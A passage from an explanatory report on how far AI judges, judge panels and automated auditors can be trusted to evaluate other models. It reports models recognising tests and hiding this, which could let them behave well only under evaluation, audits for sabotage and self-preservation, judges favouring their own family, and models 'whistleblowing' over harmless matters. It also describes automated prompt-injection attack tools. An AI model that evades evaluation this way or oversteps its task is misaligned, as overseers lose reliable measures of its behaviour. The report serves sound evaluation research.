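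The researchers then compared how much support different judges gave the same family's answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three, a difference of 7.6 points. The corrected figure for Yi was also 7.6 points. All four families showed a bias, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, and the result held when the researchers accounted for human verdicts. Familiarity may explain much of the bias, since judges found text from their own family about twice as predictable per token, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

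Favouritism can extend beyond the family. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* compares models by the answers they give rather than by who made them. The study's measure, called CAPA, has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but it also allows for accuracy, since two accurate models often agree just by both being right. Observed agreement is the probability that two models would choose the same option if each drew an answer at random according to the probabilities it gives the options. Expected agreement, which replaces kappa's chance agreement, is the figure for two independent models of the same accuracy. For questions with k options, it is:

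expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give the correct option. If both averages are 80% and there are four options, expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.013, or 0.653. An observed agreement of 0.75 would then give a similarity of (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. Different wrong answers to the same question count as disagreement.

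The researchers gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions in two forms. They used the multiple-choice versions to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to nine judge models. The judges then marked the models' written answers as right or wrong, without an answer key. The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received averaged 0.84. Some of this correlation reflects accuracy, since better models deserve higher scores. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the small Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice versions and the Llama model scored 51%.

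Shared errors would produce this pattern even if judges had no preference for a familiar style. A judge with no answer key is likely to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself.

The study also divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. This trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it. If the trend has continued since early 2025, choosing a judge from another company gives less protection than it used to. The findings are correlations from multiple-choice tests. To prove that similarity causes the higher scores, researchers would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

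### Preferring its own students

Developers often train a new model on answers written by an existing one. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the existing model then serves as the judge. Three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained two student models on each teacher's answers, one from Mistral 7B and one from Qwen2.5 14B. They started from versions without chat training, to limit the influence of text from other models. Each pair of teachers then judged their students against each other on two public sets of questions.

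For each student, the researchers compared the win rate from its own teacher with the average of the win rates from both teachers:

leakage = (win rate from own teacher − average win rate) / average win rate

The leakage score is the mean of this figure for the two students. If each teacher gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other teacher's student 40%, the score is 20%.

With the Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for the pair of GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and almost zero for GPT-4o and Llama. Results were similar with the Qwen students. A score near zero doesn't prove that two judges are fair, because both could favour the same student to the same degree.

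The researchers then changed the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data, using GPT-4o, Gemini and the Mistral students.

| Who wrote the student's training data | Leakage score |
| --- | --- |
| The judge | 23.6% |
| An earlier student of the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge (for example GPT-4o, with GPT-4 Turbo judging) | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative (for example GPT-4o, with GPT-3.5 Turbo judging) | 2.8% |

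The preference therefore remained almost as strong after an extra generation of training. It also grew as more of the training data came from the teacher, with no safe threshold. It was much weaker, at 5.2%, when the teachers only chose between answers the student had written.

The judges recognised their students' answers with only 30% to 53% accuracy. A small classifier trained to tell three students' answers apart was right 82% of the time, so the answers did differ in distinctive ways. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. A judge can evidently respond to a familiar style without being able to identify its source.

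Li and colleagues also tested remedies on comparisons that people had already judged. GPT-4's mistakes favoured its student models by 17.8 points. Adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples cut this to 7.3, while a prompt designed to reduce the bias didn't help.

### Testing a new model with the previous one

Suppose a company uses version 4 of its chatbot to grade version 5. If version 4 has to choose between its own answers and version 5's, self-preference biases the test against the new version, and the company might overlook a real improvement.

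If the test compares version 5 with a competitor's model, similarity favours the company. Awuni and colleagues measured an average family bias of 6.7 points, which is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public ranking. A bias of that size could easily change which model appears to be ahead.

Preference leakage adds to this if version 4 generated training data for version 5. The judge is then also the teacher, the arrangement with the highest leakage score. Using version 3 as the judge might reduce the leakage, but an older model may also be less accurate.

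Inflated scores are easier to correct than faults that neither version detects. When version 4 judges version 5, it can detect some mistakes, which the company may then fix, but a mistake that both versions make goes unreported. If version 5 then judges version 6, the same fault could survive several releases while test results steadily improve.

### From answer quality to safety verdicts

In most of these experiments, judges decided which answer was better or whether an answer was correct. Safety judges usually read one answer at a time, which should reduce self-preference, since Pombal and colleagues found much more of it when judges compared two answers. But in the leakage experiments, the bias was weakest on maths and stronger on questions without a single right answer, and many safety questions are of that kind.

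Pombal and colleagues also tested judges on HealthBench, which grades medical conversations against written criteria. Adjusted for its general leniency, GPT-5's score for itself was almost 5 points out of 100 higher than the score from a panel of judges. Gemma 3 4B's was nearly 11 points higher, while the Llama judges showed no strong bias. Self-preference was greater for criteria that describe something an answer should not do and for those about sending people to emergency care, both of which resemble the criteria in a safety test.

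Direct tests of safety verdicts have had mixed results. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and each model's overall record, it found that judges were modestly less likely to call an answer unacceptable when it came from a model in their own family. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. The only family-specific effect it found was that Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged its own answers slightly more strictly.

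*MHSafeEval* (2026) found no sign of family bias in verdicts on mental health conversations, but its test was weak because it measured how often a GPT judge and a Gemini judge agreed about each chatbot, not which judge was more lenient. Khullar and colleagues found large shifts in risk ratings, which is the most worrying result for safety. But those shifts arose when a model reviewed its own actions within the same conversation, so we can infer little from them about a separate judge that reads a finished transcript.

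A judge may also be lenient towards a related model because both learned the same policy. If a developer trains its models to treat detailed financial advice as acceptable, its chatbot will give such advice and its judge will pass it. The same-family effect in *CAREBench* could come from this shared training as well as from a preference for familiar text. Labels from people applying a written policy would show whether the judge had passed answers that the policy forbids.

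## Does using several models as checkers help?

A single judge may miss the faults it shares with the model it checks, so many evaluators use several judges and take a majority vote. *Safety Direction Adapter*, for example, used the majority vote of three judges. Whether such a panel helps depends on how often its members make the same mistakes.

### Why a panel should work

The argument for panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who analysed majority voting in 1785. Suppose that every voter is right more often than not and that the voters' mistakes are independent. The majority is then right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. For an odd number n of voters, each with accuracy a, the chance of a correct majority is:

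sum over i from (n + 1)/2 to n of C(n, i) × aⁱ × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose the i voters who are right. If each voter is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time with three voters and 98% with nine.

Both conditions matter. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of nine is right 27% of the time. Good judges can fall below 50% on particular kinds of item, as safety judges did in the coin-flip study when they agreed almost unanimously on wrong verdicts. If nine voters always make the same mistakes, their majority is no more accurate than any one of them.

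### Two checkers and the same mistake

The smallest possible panel has two models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that each label claims as true or false. They speak of false agreement when both models accept the same false claim, because neither model then raises an objection. The rate of false agreement is:

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

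FA is the share of false claims that both models accept, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares that the first and second models accept individually. The correlation between the two models' errors, ρ (rho), is 0 if the errors are independent and positive if the models tend to accept the same false claims. The product p₁p₂ is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the rest of the formula adds the overlap due to correlation.

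Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. With a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives the share that both accept as 0.005 + 0.3 × 0.300 × 0.218, or about 2.5%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 false claims.

| Correlation between errors | False claims that both models accept | Share of the better model's mistakes that the other model exposes |
| --- | --- | --- |
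| 0 | 5 (0.5%) | 90% |
| 0.3 | about 25 (2.5%) | about 51% |
| 0.69, the highest possible here | 50 (5%) | 0% |

The two models can't both accept more than 5% of the false claims, because the better model accepts only 5%. Within that limit, the number of mistakes that go unnoticed can vary tenfold for the same two error rates, depending on how much the models' errors overlap.

Choosing a second model only for its independence can backfire. If the evaluator replaced the model that accepts 10% of false claims with one that accepts 30%, but whose errors had a correlation of only 0.1 with the remaining model's, both models would still accept the same false claim 2.5% of the time.

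The formula gives the miss rate for an operator who investigates whenever either model flags a problem. That rule catches the most problems but produces the most false alarms. If two filters each wrongly flag 5% of good messages, independently of each other, together they flag nearly 10%. A majority vote among three or more models reduces false alarms, but it lets through any problem that most of the models miss.

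### Fifteen models in pairs

Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement among 15 models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five public datasets covering simple facts, common misconceptions, questions about a passage, whether one text implies another, and whether a film review is positive.

The researchers obtained each model's verdict on a claim in two ways. They recorded the probability that the model would answer "yes" when asked whether the claim was true, and they trained probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing the claim). A probe can pick up information that doesn't affect the model's answer, so probes on two models might share fewer errors than the models' answers do.

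Pairs of models accepted 30.2% of false claims when judged by their answers, partly because many of the models were too ready to say "yes". When the researchers made the answers as strict as the probes, which read the models' activations, the rate fell to 13.3%, compared with 9.1% for the probes. Nearly all of the remaining gap came from the probes' greater accuracy, and using probes didn't make two checkers more independent. Independent errors would produce a false agreement rate of 9.3% for answers and 5.4% for probes, while correlation added 4.0 and 3.7 percentage points respectively. The researchers had trained the probes on labelled claims but used the models' answers without any training, which may explain the difference in accuracy.

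Mixing model families had little effect on false agreement. The researchers measured this with two kinds of probe.

| | Same family | Different families |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

With logistic probes, false agreement was slightly higher for pairs of models from different families than for pairs from the same family, even though the cross-family errors were less correlated. Two families had only one model each, so these models appeared only in cross-family pairs. They were less accurate than average, which raised the cross-family figure. Without them, false agreement was 8.4% for both kinds of pair.

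Mixing model families helped by about one percentage point at best, while false agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. An evaluator would therefore learn much more by testing candidate pairs on labelled examples than by checking who developed them. But the family comparison used probes, so it is only indirect evidence about judges that write out their verdicts.

### Finding shared errors without labels

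To calculate false agreement, an evaluator has to know which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing this. They paired each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. Exactly one of the two is true, so two models that each accept both claims have accepted the same false one. The share of pairs where this happens is the consistency floor, a lower bound on false agreement.

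Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them, so false agreement is 10%. In six of those ten, both models also accept the true claim. The check finds those six without labels, so the consistency floor is 6%.

The check misses the other four. A model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one gets both wrong, but its answers are consistent. If both models do this, their answers look the same as those of two models that are right. The check also can't confirm a shared error if one model contradicts itself and the other is consistently wrong. Gorbett and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, no other statistic based on unlabelled verdicts could raise the floor.

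The consistency floor accounted for 71% to 98% of false agreement between the models' answers, depending on the dataset. These figures were high in large part because the models were biased towards "yes", which led them to accept both claims in a pair. With that bias removed, the range was 30% to 78%. For probes trained on both claims in each pair, it was 5% to 77%, because that training teaches a probe to be consistent even when it is wrong. A low floor may therefore mean that two checkers share few errors, or only that they seldom contradict themselves. The method also requires the claims in each pair to contradict each other, because if both are true, two models can accept both without making a mistake.

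Since the floor can't identify the remaining errors, the researchers trained a classifier to rank the claims that both probes had accepted by how likely they were to be false. With mass-mean probes, its AUROC was 0.82 on the kind of data it was trained on, but about 0.65 on new datasets. Giving the classifier both models' activations worked no better than giving it one model's. Logistic probes, which are more accurate checkers and were trained only to tell true claims from false ones, ranked the same claims better than the classifier did, with an AUROC of 0.90.

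### How many independent votes?

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a larger panel of nine judges from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the tests used natural language inference, in which a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common answer was used as the ground truth.

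Kohli measured the panel's effective number of votes, using a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

where n is the number of judges and φ (phi) is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If φ is 0, nine judges count as nine votes, and if φ is 1 they count as one. On a dataset called MNLI, φ was 0.391, so the panel was worth:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 ≈ 2.18 votes

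Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6 votes. The first five judges already provided 1.96.

| Test | Panel's accuracy | Best judge's accuracy | Effective votes from nine judges | Effective votes from ten simulated people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.18 | 5.79 |
| SNLI, the same task with other sentences | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.35 | 4.78 |
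| AlphaNLI, choosing between two hypotheses | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.48 | 4.03 |
| RewardBench, choosing the better of two answers | 92.7% | 95.5% | 1.99 | Not measured |

The judges' majority vote on MNLI was right 72% of the time, but it would have been right about 94% of the time if their errors had been independent. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9% of those answers were wrong.

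Rewording the instructions made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, raising φ to 0.456. Among more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, the best one that worked reliably closed only 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

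For comparison, Kohli simulated groups of ten people by drawing ten labels per item at random from the answers of the hundred annotators. These groups had about half as many effective votes as members, while the panel of nine models had about a quarter. The simulated people fell short even though the draws for any one item were independent, because some items are hard for everyone and people tended to err on the same ones. Real annotators who had trained together might do worse than the simulated ones.

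Items with no clearly right answer don't fully explain why the panel was worth so few votes. Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so a judge that gave the second most common human answer counted as wrong. But on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) addressed the objection differently, by comparing judges with the full spread of human answers. If 60% of people choose one label and 30% choose another, a perfect panel would divide its votes in the same proportions. On Kohli's three language inference datasets, a panel of 32 judges came about as close to the human spread as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human labels would. The paper estimated that adding more judges like these would never raise the figure above 4.0. When it measured how varied the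 judges' errors were, the panel matched 4.2 to 6.5 human labels. A panel's worth therefore depends on its purpose, but on every measure the 32 judges provided far fewer than 32 independent opinions.

### Different developers and different designs

The natural response is to choose judges that have less in common. Kim and colleagues, whose results for 71 models appeared earlier, also compared 349 models on 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. After adjustment for the models' accuracy and other characteristics, pairs from the same developer agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and pairs with the same architecture 7.6 points more often.

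A shared developer explains some of the overlap, but far from all of it. Among the 71 models, it added only 2.2 points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added about 5.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Choosing the most accurate model from each developer may therefore produce a panel with little independence. When Kohli did this, the seven judges were equivalent to 1.93 independent votes, compared with 2.09 for seven judges with the original panel's average correlation. Each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different developers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most alike.

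A different design may not produce different errors either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They compared the decision models with language models that reason before answering, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on tasks such as grading essays and rating chatbot replies. For one decision model, Jev, they selected 84 wrong answers that Jev had given with high confidence. Three language models judged the same items and repeated Jev's mistake in 96% of their verdicts, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

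Some of these "mistakes" may be reasonable judgments. Among items rated by several people, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about. But the other judges nearly always gave the same answer as Jev, which limits a panel's ability to catch one judge's mistakes. No panel significantly outperformed its best member in any version of the experiment.

### The case for panels

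The best judge is a demanding standard for a panel, because an evaluator often doesn't know which judge is best. A panel protects the evaluator from choosing a poor judge, even if it seldom beats the best one. On MNLI, the panel in Kohli's study had an accuracy of 72.0%, while choosing one of the nine judges at random would give 67.5% on average. The best judge on one test can also do worse on the next. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on SNLI, but its accuracy on MNLI was 68.3%, below the panel's. Verga and colleagues (2024) found that panels of smaller models did well, which is compatible with Kohli's result because, as Kohli points out, they compared the panels with the average judge.

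Sometimes a panel beats all its members. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used 21 judges (seven models from different developers, with three prompts each) to check whether product descriptions supported particular details, such as the colour of a laptop stand. The majority vote matched the reference labels for 95.0% of 12,726 products, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge. The average error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but this was evidently enough to improve accuracy by 2.9 percentage points.

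The panel's lead over the best single judge may be smaller than it looks, because the reference labels partly depended on the panel. A program had generated a label for each product, and an expert reviewed only the 11% of labels that the panel disputed. In a later check of the others, the researchers estimated that 2.4% were wrong. The panel had agreed with all of those wrong labels, so its true accuracy was probably about 93%. The best single judge would still trail the panel unless it was right on roughly 70% of the products where the panel and the label were both wrong, which is unlikely if the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

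Changing the model also helped more than changing the prompt. Panels of three different models averaged 91.8% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. An evaluator who collects three verdicts on each item should therefore get them from three models. The study had only one model from each developer, so it can't show whether the models should come from different developers.

Choosing panel members that complement each other may help a little more. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two of them with models that ranked 15th or lower. The right replacements made the panel's errors 25% to 56% more varied on their measure and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The strongest judges had been largely redundant, so removing one or two did little harm. Finding the right replacements required labelled items.

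A panel can also improve with little change in its effective number of votes. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven judges decide whether computer programs were correct, then replaced one randomly chosen vote with the result of running some of the program's tests. The effective number of votes hardly changed, but the panel's accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.3%. One vote can change only a four-to-three verdict, and accuracy on those cases rose by 11 points. Most of the panel's mistakes, 370 out of 569, had larger majorities, so changing a single vote could not have corrected them. The test result alone was right 87.6% of the time, so in this experiment using it alone was more accurate than combining it with the judges' votes. However, the test had an advantage because the full set of tests defined which programs were correct.

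None of these studies measured the effective number of votes for safety verdicts on chatbot answers. The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who also tested 32 judges on whether 1,000 online comments were toxic. This panel was worth only 2.8 human labels, compared with 4.2 to 6.5 on language inference by the same measure.

The studies disagree most about unanimous verdicts, which evaluators are most likely to accept without review. Unanimous panels were wrong 9% of the time on MNLI. In Scarinci and colleagues' study, an expert checked 100 unanimous verdicts and found no mistakes, which is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3%. A likely reason for the difference is that a product description usually settles whether a laptop stand is silver, while the people who labelled MNLI disagreed on many items. Clear-cut safety verdicts, such as those on plain refusals, probably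 resemble the product checks. Borderline answers are more like MNLI, so a person may still need to check unanimous verdicts on them.

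## What changes when a model builds or runs the whole test?

A panel of judges can vote only on the answers it receives. An automated auditor chooses the situations to test and plays everyone the tested model talks to. A judge from the same base model may then grade the result. If the auditor never creates a certain kind of situation, no judge will see how the tested model handles it.

### How an automated audit works

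Anthropic released Petri, an open-source auditing tool, in October 2025. A researcher first writes seed instructions, which describe in ordinary language what to investigate, such as whether a model would resist a shutdown. According to Anthropic, an auditor model then plans and starts a conversation for each seed with the target, the model under test. The auditor writes the target's standing instructions, plays the user and invents tools for the target to use. If the target opens an email inbox, the auditor makes up the emails. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores each transcript for qualities such as deception and sycophancy, and researchers read the most worrying ones.

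Petri explores how a model behaves across many situations. Bloom, a companion tool from December 2025, measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages:

1. Understanding: a model reads the researcher's description of the behaviour, with any example transcripts, and writes a fuller explanation of what to look for.
2. Ideation: the model writes detailed scenarios that should bring the behaviour out.
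3. Rollout: the model acts out each scenario with the target, playing both the user and the tools.
4. Judgment: a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the target showed the behaviour, and a "meta-judge" writes a report on the whole set.

The main result is the elicitation rate, usually the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues published rates for 16 models on four behaviours, including sabotage and self-preservation, and designed and generated the tests in only a few days. They used Claude Opus 4.1 at every stage, so any blind spot it has could affect the scenarios, the conversations and the scores.

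Prominent claims about alignment now depend on audits of this kind. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the Claude Opus 5 system card describes that model as Anthropic's most aligned to date on the company's automated audit.

### Where the base model's limits enter

An auditor has to write about blackmail, sabotage and delusion, which many chat models are reluctant to do because of their safety training. Bloom passes the explanation from the first stage to every later stage, partly to prevent refusals. An auditor that refused only some subjects would leave gaps in the test that the overall rate wouldn't reveal.

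The choice of model also affects which scenarios Bloom produces. Gupta and colleagues had Opus 4.1 write 100 questions for a test of political bias, then repeated this with other models and settings. GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral questions, while Grok 4 wrote the most questions with a Democratic slant. Web search also made the questions largely neutral, but more time to reason made little difference. Two evaluators who asked Bloom to measure "political bias" could therefore run quite different tests without knowing it.

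In another experiment, Opus 4.1 wrote the scenarios and judged the transcripts, and only the model playing the user changed. One target had instructions to become steadily more cheerful during a conversation. It scored about six points higher than an ordinary model on the ten-point scale when other models played the user, but only about one point higher when GPT-5 did. An evaluator who used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the trait was barely there. Gupta and colleagues nonetheless had the impression that GPT-5 was the best at simulating technical environments such as coding projects.

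The researchers checked the judging stage by scoring 40 transcripts by hand and comparing their scores with those of 11 judge models. The two best judges were Opus 4.1, with a rank correlation of 0.86, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 0.75. Both had an advantage, because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these models' mistakes. The transcripts also covered 12 behaviours, with only three or four for each, which is too few to show whether the judge is poor at recognising a particular behaviour.

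An audit can miss faults even with a good judge, because every step must succeed. The auditor must write a scenario in which the fault could appear and draw it out in conversation, and the judge must recognise it. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the audit finds about 86% of faults (0.95³). For a behaviour that the base model understands badly, each step might succeed only half the time, and the audit would find 12.5%. These invented numbers illustrate how using one base model throughout could concentrate the misses on a few kinds of behaviour.

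Bloom's settings also affect how models rank. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by how much each favoured itself when choosing between options. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when there is no agreement. W was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples and 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, but only 0.38 when they varied how hard the auditor reasoned. Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias in nearly every version, so that result looks solid, but the order of the other three depended heavily on the setup. The researchers advise anyone who cites a Bloom result to publish its full configuration.

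### Finding faults that researchers planted

Nobody knows how often a real model deceives or flatters its users, so there is no ground truth to check an auditor's results against. Gupta and colleagues therefore created ten models with known quirks. They instructed a Claude model to show a quirk, such as flattery or defending the moral worth of objects, and hid the instruction from the auditor and the judge. They ran 50 conversations with this model and 50 with the same model without the instruction.

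Bloom clearly separated the two versions for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, but the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one, so Bloom had probably measured both correctly.

This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a strong behaviour that a researcher has already named. But the researchers gave Bloom the same description of each quirk that they had used to instruct the altered model. An auditor looking for an unknown fault has no such description, and a fault that arises in training may appear less often or less openly than one a model has been instructed to show.

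Petri is meant for that more open search. In a pilot with 14 models and 111 seed scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly below GPT-5's. Anthropic, which developed Petri, described the results as very provisional because 111 scenarios miss many unusual situations and current models are limited as auditors. It considers individual examples of bad behaviour informative regardless of the averages. A later version, described in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, has more than 170 seeds.

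### Thousands of test cases, few ideas

Adding more tests helps only if they differ in ways that matter. Suppose an airline's auditor produces 5,000 conversations with the airline's booking assistant, and in 4,900 of them a customer demands a refund in slightly different words. The airline learns a lot about how the assistant handles refund demands but little about what it does when someone asks for another passenger's itinerary.

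*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this problem in automated tests for prompt injection. The researchers compared two published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which train a model to write injections by rewarding it whenever one works. They used each tool to attack two small models, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, acting as agents on 560 practice tasks. They then collected all the injections that worked and trained the attacked model to resist them, either by reinforcement learning (rewarding it for finishing the user's task and ignoring the injection) or by supervised fine-tuning (having it copy the actions it took when there was no injection).

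They then tested the hardened agents on 40 tasks from another benchmark, using three attacks not used in training. The last two columns give the highest attack success rate among the three.

| Agent and tool | Practice tasks compromised | Working injections collected | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B, RL-Hammer | 33.4% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
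| Qwen3 4B, PISmith | 68.8% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RL-Hammer | 25.2% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISmith | 27.3% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |

PISmith found more working injections for both agents, but training on its collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. The largest gap was 19 hijacked tasks against 11, out of 40 (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*), and the other three were one or two tasks each. The experiment shows that a much larger collection needn't give a better defence, but not that larger collections make agents worse.

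Supervised fine-tuning lowered the attack success rates, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the Llama agent completed from 40% to about 16%. An agent that stops working when it meets anything unusual will resist many attacks, so an attack success rate should be read alongside a measure of useful work.

He and colleagues suspected that the tools were reusing a few methods with new wording. Both tools have features that encourage variety, but these respond to differences in the text, so a model can satisfy them by rephrasing. The researchers used a language model to describe how each successful injection worked, then grouped the descriptions into basic strategies. A second model rated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), how fully those strategies explained injections from a separate attack that neither tool had produced.

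This score should have risen as a tool's collection grew if the tool kept finding new methods. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 for Qwen and 0.35 for Llama. PISmith's stayed flat or drifted down after the first two of nine stages. The researchers' own tool, PIPETTE, gives an extra reward for successful injections that the known strategies don't explain. Its score reached about 0.60 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama.

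The evidence fits the proposed explanation but has two weaknesses. Language models described the strategies and rated the coverage, so if both models overlook the same difference between two injections, the score will count them as repeats. The unseen injections also came from only one kind of attack.

RL-Hammer and PISmith narrow their search because training rewards any success, including a repeat. Petri and Bloom use instruction-following models without this extra training, so the result doesn't directly apply to them, but they can still produce repetitive tests. When Bloom's diversity setting is 0.2, a set of 50 tests contains ten separate scenarios with four variations on each. Gupta and colleagues found that the meta-judge's diversity ratings rose and fell with this setting, so it can detect variations made on purpose. It is less clear whether it would detect that 50 scenarios that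 look different all test the same weakness.

### When the target recognises a test

An auditor model that is testing for blackmail has a reason to fill an inbox with secrets. Real inboxes are mostly mundane, so the target model may notice that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can both deceive and recognise tests could behave well during them and differently in use.

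Anthropic found a related problem when it used Petri to study whistleblowing. It gave models a routine task, such as summarising documents, inside an invented organisation and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the files. Some models tried to report the organisation even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggests that the models may have been following a familiar kind of story. If so, the audit measured how they respond to a cover-up story, which may be a poor guide to what they would do in a real office.

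Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have studied whether new models recognise tests during pre-release evaluations. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they expected. In one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report on the research, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its thoughts.

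The 96% figure means that Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility of a test almost every time. It doesn't show that the model concluded it was in a test, or that it behaved differently as a result. Judging whether the model can tell tests from real work would also require the rate in real work. If it raised the possibility in 90% of ordinary jobs, 96% would be little evidence that it can tell the difference, but if it did so in 5%, the test must have looked very artificial. The figure also isn't a comparison between scenarios written by models and those written by people, so it can't show that automated auditors make the problem worse.

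Other evidence fills some of these gaps, though for different models. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model appears largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use internally, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Identification had risen from its predecessor's 72% while disclosure had fallen from 11%, so an evaluator who searched only the transcripts would have thought that recognition was becoming rarer.

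The most relevant figure for model-written tests comes from Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined each transcript, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it had in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the model's system card gives little information about how the awareness changed its behaviour. It could have made the model more careful, in which case the audit makes the model look better behaved than it is, or more willing to misbehave because nothing seemed real.

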